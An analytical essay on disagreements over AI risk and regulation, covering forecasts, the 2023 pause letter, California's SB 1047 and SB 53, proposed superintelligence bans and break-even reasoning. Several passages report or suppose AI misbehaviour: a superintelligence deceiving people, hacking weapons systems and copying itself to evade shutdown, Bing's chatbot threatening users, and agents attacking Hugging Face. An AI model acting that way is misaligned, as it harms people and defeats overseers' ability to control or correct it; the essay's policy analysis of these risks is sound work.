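Byrnes noticed in 2023 that some safety researchers say AGI may well not be a language model but plan as though it will be. He based this on what he had read and what he had heard at conferences, not on a survey. Judged by their conduct, these researchers seem inconsistent. A charitable explanation is that they are concentrating on the more urgent danger, but some of them may not believe the probabilities they state.

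A person can reasonably put all their effort into one of two possibilities. For example, a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may sensibly treat the one that has a drug. So a safety researcher's choice of project doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Inconsistency is easier to see in the dates people forecast for AGI. A researcher might give language models a 50% chance of being the route to AGI, and think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2032 if they are and a 20% chance if they aren't. Her overall figure should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. If she tells a journalist 80%, she has left out the possibility that language models aren't the route, and urgency doesn't excuse that. Byrnes suspected that something like this was happening, with a few people saying outright that scale was all AI needed, but many more assuming it when they estimated when AGI would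 arrive and how much computing power it would use.

The omission matters less after the results of 2026, because the language-model route now deserves more weight than it did in 2023. A researcher who said 50% but acted as if she believed 90% may turn out to have been right, but she was still inconsistent at the time.

Vague forecasts are a problem on this side too. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at both one in five and one in three, and has not given dates. The two figures may come from different times, but without a date, nobody can show that the forecast failed, so Alexander would never be forced to revise it. The scenario he co-wrote is easier to test. It named 2027 as the most likely year, and he and his co-authors said at the time that their median estimates were somewhat later, so readers will soon be able to check its forecast.

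Some people who fear the technology also build it. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatories employed by leading AI companies, according to its website. They ask for tools to slow AI down and warn of "a real risk" that it will develop faster than anyone can understand or control, though most presumably stayed in their jobs after signing.

They attribute this to the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Similarly, a fisherman who fears that the cod will run out may campaign for a limit on everyone's catch but keep fishing until there is one, because stopping alone would only leave more fish for his neighbours. His conduct fits his belief as long as he supports the limit when it comes. If he lobbies against it, or objects to every version that would bind his own boat, people can fairly doubt that he meant what he said.

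The comparison makes the employees look slightly better than it should. A single fisherman has almost no effect on the cod, but a few hundred researchers with rare skills might make a real difference to how fast AI improves. Those who could slow it by leaving need a stronger reason to stay, such as believing that their company would be safer with them in it.

### Whether a refuted sceptic must worry more

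Someone who said in 2023 that AI would never do serious mathematics has been proved wrong. Whether this should make her more afraid of superintelligence depends on why she wasn't worried about it before.

Someone who was calm because AI was not very capable should worry more if it improves, unless she finds another reason not to. Suppose she used to think superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2060, and that the risk of catastrophe was 20% if it did and 1% if it didn't. Her overall estimate of the risk was then about 3%. If the events of 2026 persuade her to raise the chance of superintelligence to 40%, her overall estimate rises to nearly 9%. To keep it at 3%, she would have to lower her estimate of the risk if superintelligence arrives from 20% to about 6%.

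She might have grounds for some of that cut. She may think that because AI became brilliant at mathematics while remaining poor at judgement, superintelligence will be similarly uneven and therefore easier to contain. She would also have to consider contrary evidence, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. But she can't lower the conditional risk just because the total has become uncomfortable.

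A sceptic whose view never relied on AI being bad at things has little reason to change it when AI succeeds. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, but they still put the risk at about 0.1%. Similarly, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis need not make Narayanan more worried, unless he comes to think that self-improving AI has arrived.

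Becoming convinced that language models will lead to AGI could even leave a person slightly less afraid. Byrnes thinks AGI built by making language models bigger would be a little less dangerous than the kind he expects. If enough theorems persuaded him that language models will reach AGI, he would have to expect it sooner and lower his estimate of the conditional risk. He might then be more afraid about the next ten years but less afraid about the century as a whole.

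## What each combination of views implies for regulation

You can't tell which laws someone should support just from how highly she rates today's AI and how much she fears a takeover. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he would let governments keep dangerous AI products off the market. Byrnes fears a takeover more than most people, yet he thinks a limit on large training runs could bring dangerous AI sooner.

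Thompson's two opinions are consistent because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a company has to reorganise its work first. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this in their reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Doubt about AI's effect on the economy is therefore not a reason to doubt the risk of misuse.

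The table matches the five doubts to five kinds of rule.

| Rule | Doubts that weaken the case for it | Doubts that leave it standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rules on present harms** | Impact doubt, for harms that need rapid adoption, such as sudden mass unemployment | All the others, and performance doubt often strengthens it |
| **Resilience** | Performance doubt, for defences against very capable attackers | Method, timing, impact and possibility doubt |
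| **Disclosure and testing duties** | None by much | All five |
| **Limits on large training runs** | Method, timing, impact and possibility doubt | Performance doubt |
| **A ban on superintelligence** | Timing, impact and possibility doubt | Performance and method doubt |

### Present harms and resilience

Patients most need protection from hospital software when it works badly, so performance doubters have a strong reason to want rules on it. Impact doubters have a different reason to want regulation. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become far more important than catastrophe. These problems come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends and don't involve superintelligence. Someone who fears takeover may give such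 rules a lower priority, but her view gives her no reason to oppose them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort the measures into four groups and hope for agreement on three of them:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as the press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge and expertise that governments need, for example by funding research on risks;
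- practical defences that help whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining group of measures includes promoting competition, releasing models for anyone to download and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, but still cautiously recommend them and want governments to be ready to change course. Fear of superintelligence matters here, because someone who thinks it is likely to arrive, and that the risk would be high if it did, should want the strongest models kept out of general circulation.

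Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience is computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have used them too, and companies have paid outsiders to report flaws. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

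They don't expect this to happen by itself. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies have weak defences, and the American government is poor at the patient work across many agencies that resilience needs, which is a serious weakness in the policy. Resilience also does more to reduce *m*, the chance of catastrophe from lesser systems, than the conditional risk. Better defences would help hospitals against criminals, but a superintelligence that could outwit every defender would probably get past them.

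### Disclosure and testing duties

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, which requires makers to disclose information about their products, such as nutrition facts. The paper accepts that ignorance about AI can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argues that it is a reason to require disclosure soon, because disclosure reduces that ignorance.

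They list 15 measures of this kind. Developers of the most advanced systems would register those systems with the government, pay independent assessors to test them, record how to shut them down and report serious incidents. None of this requires a legislature to decide which danger is the real one. A performance doubter has reason to welcome the tests, because the results may prove her right. A possibility doubter has one fewer reason to support the rules, but the reasons concerning fraud, security and bias still apply.

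The rules would require some paperwork from companies, much of which the largest developers have already promised to do. However, the resulting reports can prevent harm only if somebody reads them and has the power to act.

Method doubt also makes it harder to decide who should have to report. Many proposals apply only to systems whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because a company covered by mistake faces, at worst, some unnecessary paperwork. But Byrnes thinks that, with better algorithms, the computing power behind GPT-4 would be plenty for AI that transforms the world, and much less might do. A registration duty that covered only the biggest training runs might therefore never apply to the system he fears.

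### Limits on large training runs

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training AI systems larger than any before. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes responded that a pause was probably good if transformative AI comes from systems close to today's language models, maybe good if it comes from more distantly related systems, and probably counterproductive if it comes from something else.

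He argues that the effect of limiting the size of language models depends on what is holding researchers back. If the models only need to get bigger to become dangerous, a limit delays the danger and gives people more time to prepare. If a dangerous system requires a new algorithm, companies that can't build bigger models would put more of their effort into developing better algorithms, the work that leads to such a system.

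A simple inequality shows how the two possibilities trade off. Let *p* be the chance that language models lead to transformative AI, *g* the amount by which a pause lowers the risk if they do, and *b* the amount by which it raises the risk if they don't. The pause helps overall if:

*p*·*g* > (1 − *p*)·*b*

If *g* and *b* are equal, the pause is worthwhile whenever *p* is above one half. A firm method doubter who sets *p* at 0.1 should support it only if *g* is more than nine times *b*. So two people can be equally afraid of superintelligence and disagree about a pause because one has less confidence in language models. The results of 2026 are a reason to raise *p*, and for anyone who accepts Byrnes's argument, they strengthen the case for a limit.

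The argument relies on his guess that companies treat scale and better algorithms as substitutes. Researchers also need computing power to test new ideas, so a strict limit on it might slow progress on both. His worry is most convincing for a limit on only the very largest training runs, because that would not affect those experiments.

Byrnes would prefer to slow the spread of ideas. He asks researchers not to publish insights that could lead to transformative AI, and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He points out that companies in most other industries, such as SpaceX, publish far less than AI companies do. He doesn't expect this to delay transformative AI by much. A government could hardly enforce it without censoring science.

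### A ban on superintelligence

Steven Pinker once wrote that the simple way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". He was arguing against worrying about such machines, but people who fear them can adopt his advice as a policy.

Doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence doesn't undermine the case for a ban, because a ban can prohibit superintelligence regardless of how it is built. It does make the ban harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre full of chips much more easily than they can find a new idea. Doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon makes a ban less urgent but also less burdensome, since forbidding something that nobody can yet do takes little away from anyone.

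Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible may still object to a ban on building it. A workable ban would have to stop people some distance short of superintelligence, so in her view it would forbid useful research to prevent something that could never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect enforcement to get harsher as training becomes cheaper and more people can afford to break the rules.

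### The case for waiting

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI said that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that somebody should first have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces his comparison to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine was invented.

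LeCun expects AI to become safe the way cars and aeroplanes did. In remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says engineers will build it, find the faults and improve it. He says mistakes may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. This assumes the point in dispute, because people who fear takeover think one of those mistakes could leave nobody able to correct it. Trial and error works for aircraft because the people on the ground survive a crash and can investigate it.

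The history of aviation also supports LeCun less than it seems to. In 1926, a year after his imaginary warning, the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. This was decades before passenger jets crossed the Atlantic. Lawmakers set up institutions that could later deal with jet engines without knowing how one would be designed. LeCun's comparison is a good argument against writing detailed safety standards for superintelligence now, but a poor one against requiring registration and incident reports.

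Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) makes a more worried case for waiting. It accepts that developing superintelligence would be extremely risky until there is progress on alignment, but says there is "plenty of time" because there was then no evidence that AI agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fifteen months later, METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic made that claim about the evidence out of date.

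### Checkpoints along the way

Waiting would be safer if society were sure to get a clear chance to intervene later. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that it would get several such chances. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before a superintelligence could do without people, somebody would have to automate mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping, and robots are improving much more slowly than software. To kill large numbers of people directly, it would need control of weapons. Richards and colleagues call each of these steps a checkpoint, where people could see the danger growing and stop.

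Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before superintelligence exists and those after. They think the later ones offer little protection, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it and break into the systems that control weapons. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

This reply depends on how much intelligence alone can achieve, which is what impact doubters dispute. It should persuade someone who already thinks a superintelligence would be very powerful, but it gives Richards and colleagues little reason to change their minds about robots and mines.

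Swoboda and colleagues' argument about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build superintelligence at all, is harder to dismiss. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to build it. New abilities often surprise developers, who understand little of how their own models work. Competition also gives each company a reason to play down the danger. None of the leading companies paused when the 2023 letter asked them to, and they have more money at stake now.

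A checkpoint is only useful if someone is monitoring it. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore has a reason to support the disclosure and testing rules. Without them, the public might learn that a checkpoint had been passed only if the companies chose to say so.

### How much evidence to demand first

Casper and colleagues argue that regulators who wait for proof are more likely to miss some dangers than others. Companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed it without publishing a report on what went wrong. Gradual effects on society are harder to measure than test scores. A system can also work well until it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle *Challenger* did after nine successful launches.

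Governor Gavin Newsom of California and some members of Congress had demanded evidence when they opposed a state AI safety bill. Casper and colleagues also quote Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in a 2024 book that estimating the probability of AGI risk isn't meaningful. But Casper and colleagues disagree with them less than the quotation suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor also call for "evidence-seeking policies" in a 2025 essay, including duties to report on how people use AI and how it fails.

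The philosopher Huw Price also uses *Challenger* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals fail, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about one in 100.

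Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough safety standard for AI. The median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting experiment put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, which is 10,000 times higher. The comparison is shaky, because a flight lasts a few hours and happens 100,000 times a day, and nobody knows what the equivalent unit for AI should be. Still, 0.1% would look negligible only under a very unusual choice of unit.

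Price concludes that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want to disregard the danger. That is reasonable when the question is whether to study or monitor it. But it doesn't follow that people who propose a ban can leave their opponents to prove the ban unnecessary, because a mistaken ban also harms people.

### A break-even test

Whether to act now depends on what might happen during the wait. Let *q* be the chance that superintelligence arrives before a later law could take effect. As before, *h* is the conditional risk. Let *r* be the share of that risk the rule would remove, *D* the loss in a catastrophe, and *c* the cost of the rule. Passing the rule now is worthwhile if:

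*q*·*h*·*r*·*D* > *c*

The left-hand side is the loss an early rule can be expected to prevent. With *q* = 0.1, *h* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, their product is 0.003, so the rule is worth up to 0.3% of *D*.

Method doubt and timing doubt lower *q*, impact doubt lowers *h*, and possibility doubt makes *q* zero or close to zero. Performance doubt about today's systems barely changes any of these values unless it is also a reason to expect slow progress. Byrnes's objection to a pause is that *r* may be negative.

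The speed of lawmaking also affects *q*. Suppose a later law would take three years to come into force. For a method doubter, the Lindy rule gives a 25% chance that an idea as important as the transformer will appear in that time. If one such idea in five led quickly to superintelligence, *q* would be about 5%, and the regulation would still be worth 0.15% of *D*.

Suppose *D* is $1,000 trillion, which is a little less than ten years of the world's economic output and includes nothing for the value of lives. At the original figures, the rule is worth up to $3 trillion. If *h* is instead 0.13%, the rough upper limit for the sceptics in the forecasting experiment, the rule is worth up to $13 billion.

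Both people should accept a testing duty that costs $1 billion each time and removes a tenth of the risk. Even if it removed only a hundredth, the sceptic should accept a cost of up to $1.3 billion. At *r* = 0.1, the worried person should also accept a limit on training that costs $500 billion in delayed benefits, but that is far more than the sceptic should accept. The costs are invented, but they show why people with very different fears may agree about cheap rules and disagree about expensive ones.

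*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies a test like this to the danger that scientific progress will make biological disasters more likely. The danger would cancel out the benefits of science if it were equivalent to losing half of humanity every 320 years. That rate of loss is about 77 times what superforecasters expect and four times what specialists expect. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 18, but both are below the level that would cancel out the benefits, so deciding whether science is worth the risk doesn't require settling which group is right.

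*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger from AI, even using LeCun's low estimate of that danger. However, this figure assumes that the sacrifice eliminates the danger completely (*r* = 1). No real law does that, and one that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth much less.

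### When the possible loss is enormous

If *D* is large enough, the test seems to justify almost anything. Richards and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is supposed to make belief in God the only rational choice, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They note that people don't set priorities this way, since humanity spends relatively little on protection from asteroids.

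Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers someone who compares a 10% risk to Pascal's wager, but not the complaint that a one-in-a-billion chance could justify the same measures if the speaker counted enough future generations in *D*.

Such a speaker also has to count the disasters that the rule might cause. For example, a rule that puts all advanced AI under one authority might lower the chance of a takeover by 0.3 percentage points but raise the chance of an equally terrible permanent dictatorship by 0.4. A larger *D* would then strengthen the case against the rule. When the stakes are enormous on both sides, the decision depends on which probability changes more, and the size of *D* doesn't determine that.

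Critics of strict rules most often object that they would concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would leave many products relying on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all, as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. They add that only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for thorough safety research. LeCun has warned, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, that early regulation could strengthen the dominance of big technology companies. He worked at the time for Meta, which is one of those companies, though it was giving its models away.

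Governments have also restricted useful technology by mistake. The United States once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that strict limits on AI would sacrifice a lot for a short delay, because freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. A delay of a few months is poor protection against a criminal who can wait, but it might be worth more to a government that had just learned that a company's AI was rapidly improving itself.

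Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting probabilities into such calculations. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has comparable models or past cases for AI, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong, and would avoid restrictions on freedom that reasonable people could reject.

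This is good advice, but it still depends on the estimates, because calling a policy harmless means judging that its downsides are small compared with what it might prevent. The asteroid example also supports spending money before the danger is certain, since astronomers could rule out the collision only because somebody had paid for telescopes.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People who can't agree on *h* may still agree on a law. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend this in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They use a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement", for an agreement on what to do that leaves the reasons open. They think it suits urgent practical questions whose underlying theoretical disputes are unlikely to be resolved soon. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed in much the same way, accepting a list of rights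 without settling the reasons for them.

The suggested rules for AI cover military uses and disinformation. One person may vote for a disinformation rule to protect the next election, while another may vote for the same rule so that society can still think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor reached such agreement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together for Asterisk in 2025. In a separate reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overturn the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Yet both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology.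 They also agree that a rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if a company kept it secret.

Both sides predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 make that forecast look doubtful, but the policies both sides support don't depend on it.

Others whose views differ more reach similar conclusions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about AI but may be right about policy, because hostile countries will improve their attacks and nobody should slow down the defences. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends resilience as part of a strategy for international competition.

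Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. This one already excludes open models, since Narayanan and Kapoor favour them for resilience, but open models would make a superintelligence harder to contain. The agreement could also fail if AI began to improve itself quickly, because one side would then want to halt the work and the other might not. Agreeing too early can also cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy.

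Vague wording is another danger, because nearly everyone can support the principle that developers should be responsible and then find that they meant different things by it. Stix and Maas advise sticking to concrete measures, such as certifying a product only after it passes named safety tests. The camps would still have to agree on the tests, and a sceptic who wants tests for discrimination may not want to fund tests of whether a model can copy itself.

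## Laws and campaigns on which both camps took sides

The pause letter of March 2023 produced an unplanned agreement of the kind Stix and Maas describe. People who feared extinction signed the letter alongside people who had told the public not to fear superintelligence. Yudkowsky and several prominent critics of AI companies refused to sign.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if the companies didn't agree to it quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also called for AI regulators, ways to identify synthetic media, audits, and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) said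 the pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's website.

The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes Bengio, Elon Musk and MIRI's Nate Soares. It also includes Marcus, who had just called language models an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who later forecast that AI would raise productivity only modestly. Grady Booch, an IBM software engineer whose 2016 TED talk is titled "Don't fear superintelligent AI", is also on the list.

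In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

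The early signatories who spoke to the researchers signed the letter mainly to draw attention to their concerns. Some wanted regulators to act, some wanted the public to notice, and one hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Everyone the researchers heard from thought AI development was moving too fast, but their worries ranged from misinformation and lost jobs to the concentration of power. About three-quarters of the people emailed didn't contribute, so the proportions may not hold for all the early signatories, let alone the thousands who signed later. Still, the interviews show that signing the letter was poor evidence of a belief that AI would cause human extinction.

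A colleague asked Marcus whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI, and Marcus replied that he was more worried about how little control people had over the systems they already used. When a Google researcher asked him to rank AI against other dangers, he answered that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but doctors should still work on sepsis.

The critics who refused had some of the same worries. The letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models, but four of its authors publicly rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" made the products sound more capable than they were and drew attention away from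 exploited workers and stolen data. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Narayanan and Kapoor objected on similar grounds in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They pointed out that pausing new models would do nothing about the ones already in use. For example, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology, since a model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. Yet in a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called questions about losing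 control of AI "valid long-term concerns", though he said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

Yudkowsky refused for the opposite reason. He wrote in *Time* that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

People's opinions of current AI did not reliably predict whether they signed the letter. Marcus, Gebru and Narayanan all thought companies were overselling language models, but only Marcus signed. They disagreed about whether talk of future danger helps or hurts efforts to deal with present harm. Marcus thought both deserved concern, while Gebru and Narayanan thought the letter would help the companies it criticised.

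### California's two bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. The state could sue a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

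Bengio and Hinton supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked the governor to sign it.

Neither LeCun nor Marcus thinks language models will become AGI, but they took opposite sides on SB 1047. LeCun campaigned against the bill, arguing that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than research, and that the existential risk behind the bill was an illusion. Marcus wanted the governor to sign it, though he thought it didn't go nearly far enough. Their shared doubt about language models can't explain this disagreement. LeCun trusted engineers to fix problems as they arose, while Marcus didn't trust the companies to police themselves.

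Narayanan and Kapoor's principles give reasons both for and against SB 1047. Their reply to the pause letter recommended product-safety and consumer-protection rules, which would differ between a search engine and a medical tool. SB 1047 would instead have put duties on whoever trained the model, whatever people used it for. But it would also have required incident reports and protected whistleblowers, two measures they have since recommended.

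Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Byrnes, who fears AI takeover far more than Newsom seems to, has the same objection to rules based on the size of a training run.

A year later Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law omits the earlier bill's compulsory audits and liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed it, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, helped to lead the expert group whose report shaped it. Dropping the expensive duties and keeping the disclosure rules made the law easier for both camps to accept, but also weaker, because a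 company can comply by publishing a poor safety plan and following it.

### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users had expected a bigger improvement. Within days David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong.

He said people who predicted doom had expected one leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become godlike. Instead, several companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. He thought this might be the best possible outcome, since no single company would control the technology.

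Part of this was still true more than a year later, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all building leading models. But competition between companies is compatible with most warnings about superintelligence. MIRI's argument applies equally if five companies reach superintelligence within a few months of each other, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* named competition as a reason nobody slows down. At most, Sacks had evidence against a sudden leap by one company in the near future.

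The wider inference, that a disappointing product showed the danger to be imaginary, has held up poorly. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days that June and then restricted OpenAI's too. These events show how little one product launch could establish about the next year, though they don't show that a takeover is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned readers not to treat GPT-5 as a reason to adopt their thesis.

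### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 134,000 people have signed.

The statement gives no date and makes no claim about language models, so people can support it even if they think today's products are useless and superintelligence is 50 years away. It also avoids the quarrel that the phrase "powerful digital minds" caused in 2023. It attracted people who agree on little else, including Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

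However, sceptics of language models would disagree about the conditions for lifting the ban. If LeCun is right that engineers make a technology safe only by building it and correcting its faults, scientists could never reach the required agreement during the ban, and a temporary ban would become permanent.

### Whether a treaty can ban what does not exist

Andrea Miotti tried to turn this appeal into a policy in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban. He argues that no foreseeable technical method would keep people in control of AI vastly more capable than they are, so countries should agree not to build it and should use sanctions or export controls against anyone who tries.

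He argues that enforcement is possible because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Satellites can also see the data centres, which use as much power as small cities. He admits that better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence cheap enough to build without being detected, and he thinks that could happen within a few years.

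Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, replied in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." He thinks highly of today's AI and reports that his colleagues, from physicists to historians, say it is transforming their work.

Taken literally, that is false. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle, and many countries prohibit cloning human beings although nobody is known to have done it. Kaplan's better argument is that no test separates a superintelligence from an ordinary advanced system, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. An inspector who would recognise a cloned baby might not recognise a training run that was about to produce a superintelligence, so a workable ban would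 have to cover a lot of harmless research.

Kaplan also points out that data centres have many uses. He writes that treating every large one as an attempt at superintelligence would be like assuming that every speedboat off South America is carrying drugs. But a coastguard can stop a speedboat and check. Inspectors would use satellites to decide where to go, and would then have to find out what the chips there were doing. Kaplan doesn't discuss Miotti's point about the few companies that make the chips.

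One of Kaplan's two reasons for thinking the danger is imaginary is that improvement always reaches a limit. A programmer can keep making a web browser faster, but it will never fetch a page before the user asks for it. That is true, but it doesn't show that the limit for intelligence is near the human level.

His other reason is that computers have no goals except the ones people give them. He was writing the day after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he stressed that the AI had finished its assigned task and reported the results instead of pursuing plans of its own. He says that if an AI did something other than what its users wanted, that would be a "bug". He doesn't seem to notice how much this concedes to alignment researchers, who worry about this kind of bug in systems too capable for people to correct. Whether anyone calls it a goal would make little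 difference to the people harmed.

Miotti wants a ban and Kaplan wants rules on particular uses, but both think AI is already very powerful, so their opinion of current systems can't explain the difference. They disagree about whether a more capable system could act against its makers' wishes and whether governments could enforce a ban.

### Sceptics in the room

People who doubt that AGI is coming can find it hard to be heard in discussions about AI safety. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who studies how AI fails, compares attending a conference on AGI to attending a service of somebody else's religion. He says attendees are sincere and well-meaning, but that those who raise doubts tend to apologise first and insist they aren't sceptics.

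Salvaggio argues that this politeness leads to worse policy. To avoid endless arguments about belief, the participants adopt a shared vocabulary, and people who expect AGI wrote most of it. Lawmakers then hear more about systems that scheme and deceive than about the companies that decide where to install them. He thinks believing in AGI is one of its biggest risks. An official who has heard that superhuman AI is six to ten years away may assume that today's version is good enough to decide who receives benefits, whereas a sceptic would ask how often it gets the answer wrong.

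Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, adds in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025) that a failed forecast can do lasting damage. He compares superintelligence to fusion power, which he has long supported and which has also attracted extravagant promises. If a government cuts climate monitoring or education because it expects AI to solve problems in those areas soon, the cuts will remain when the AI doesn't arrive.

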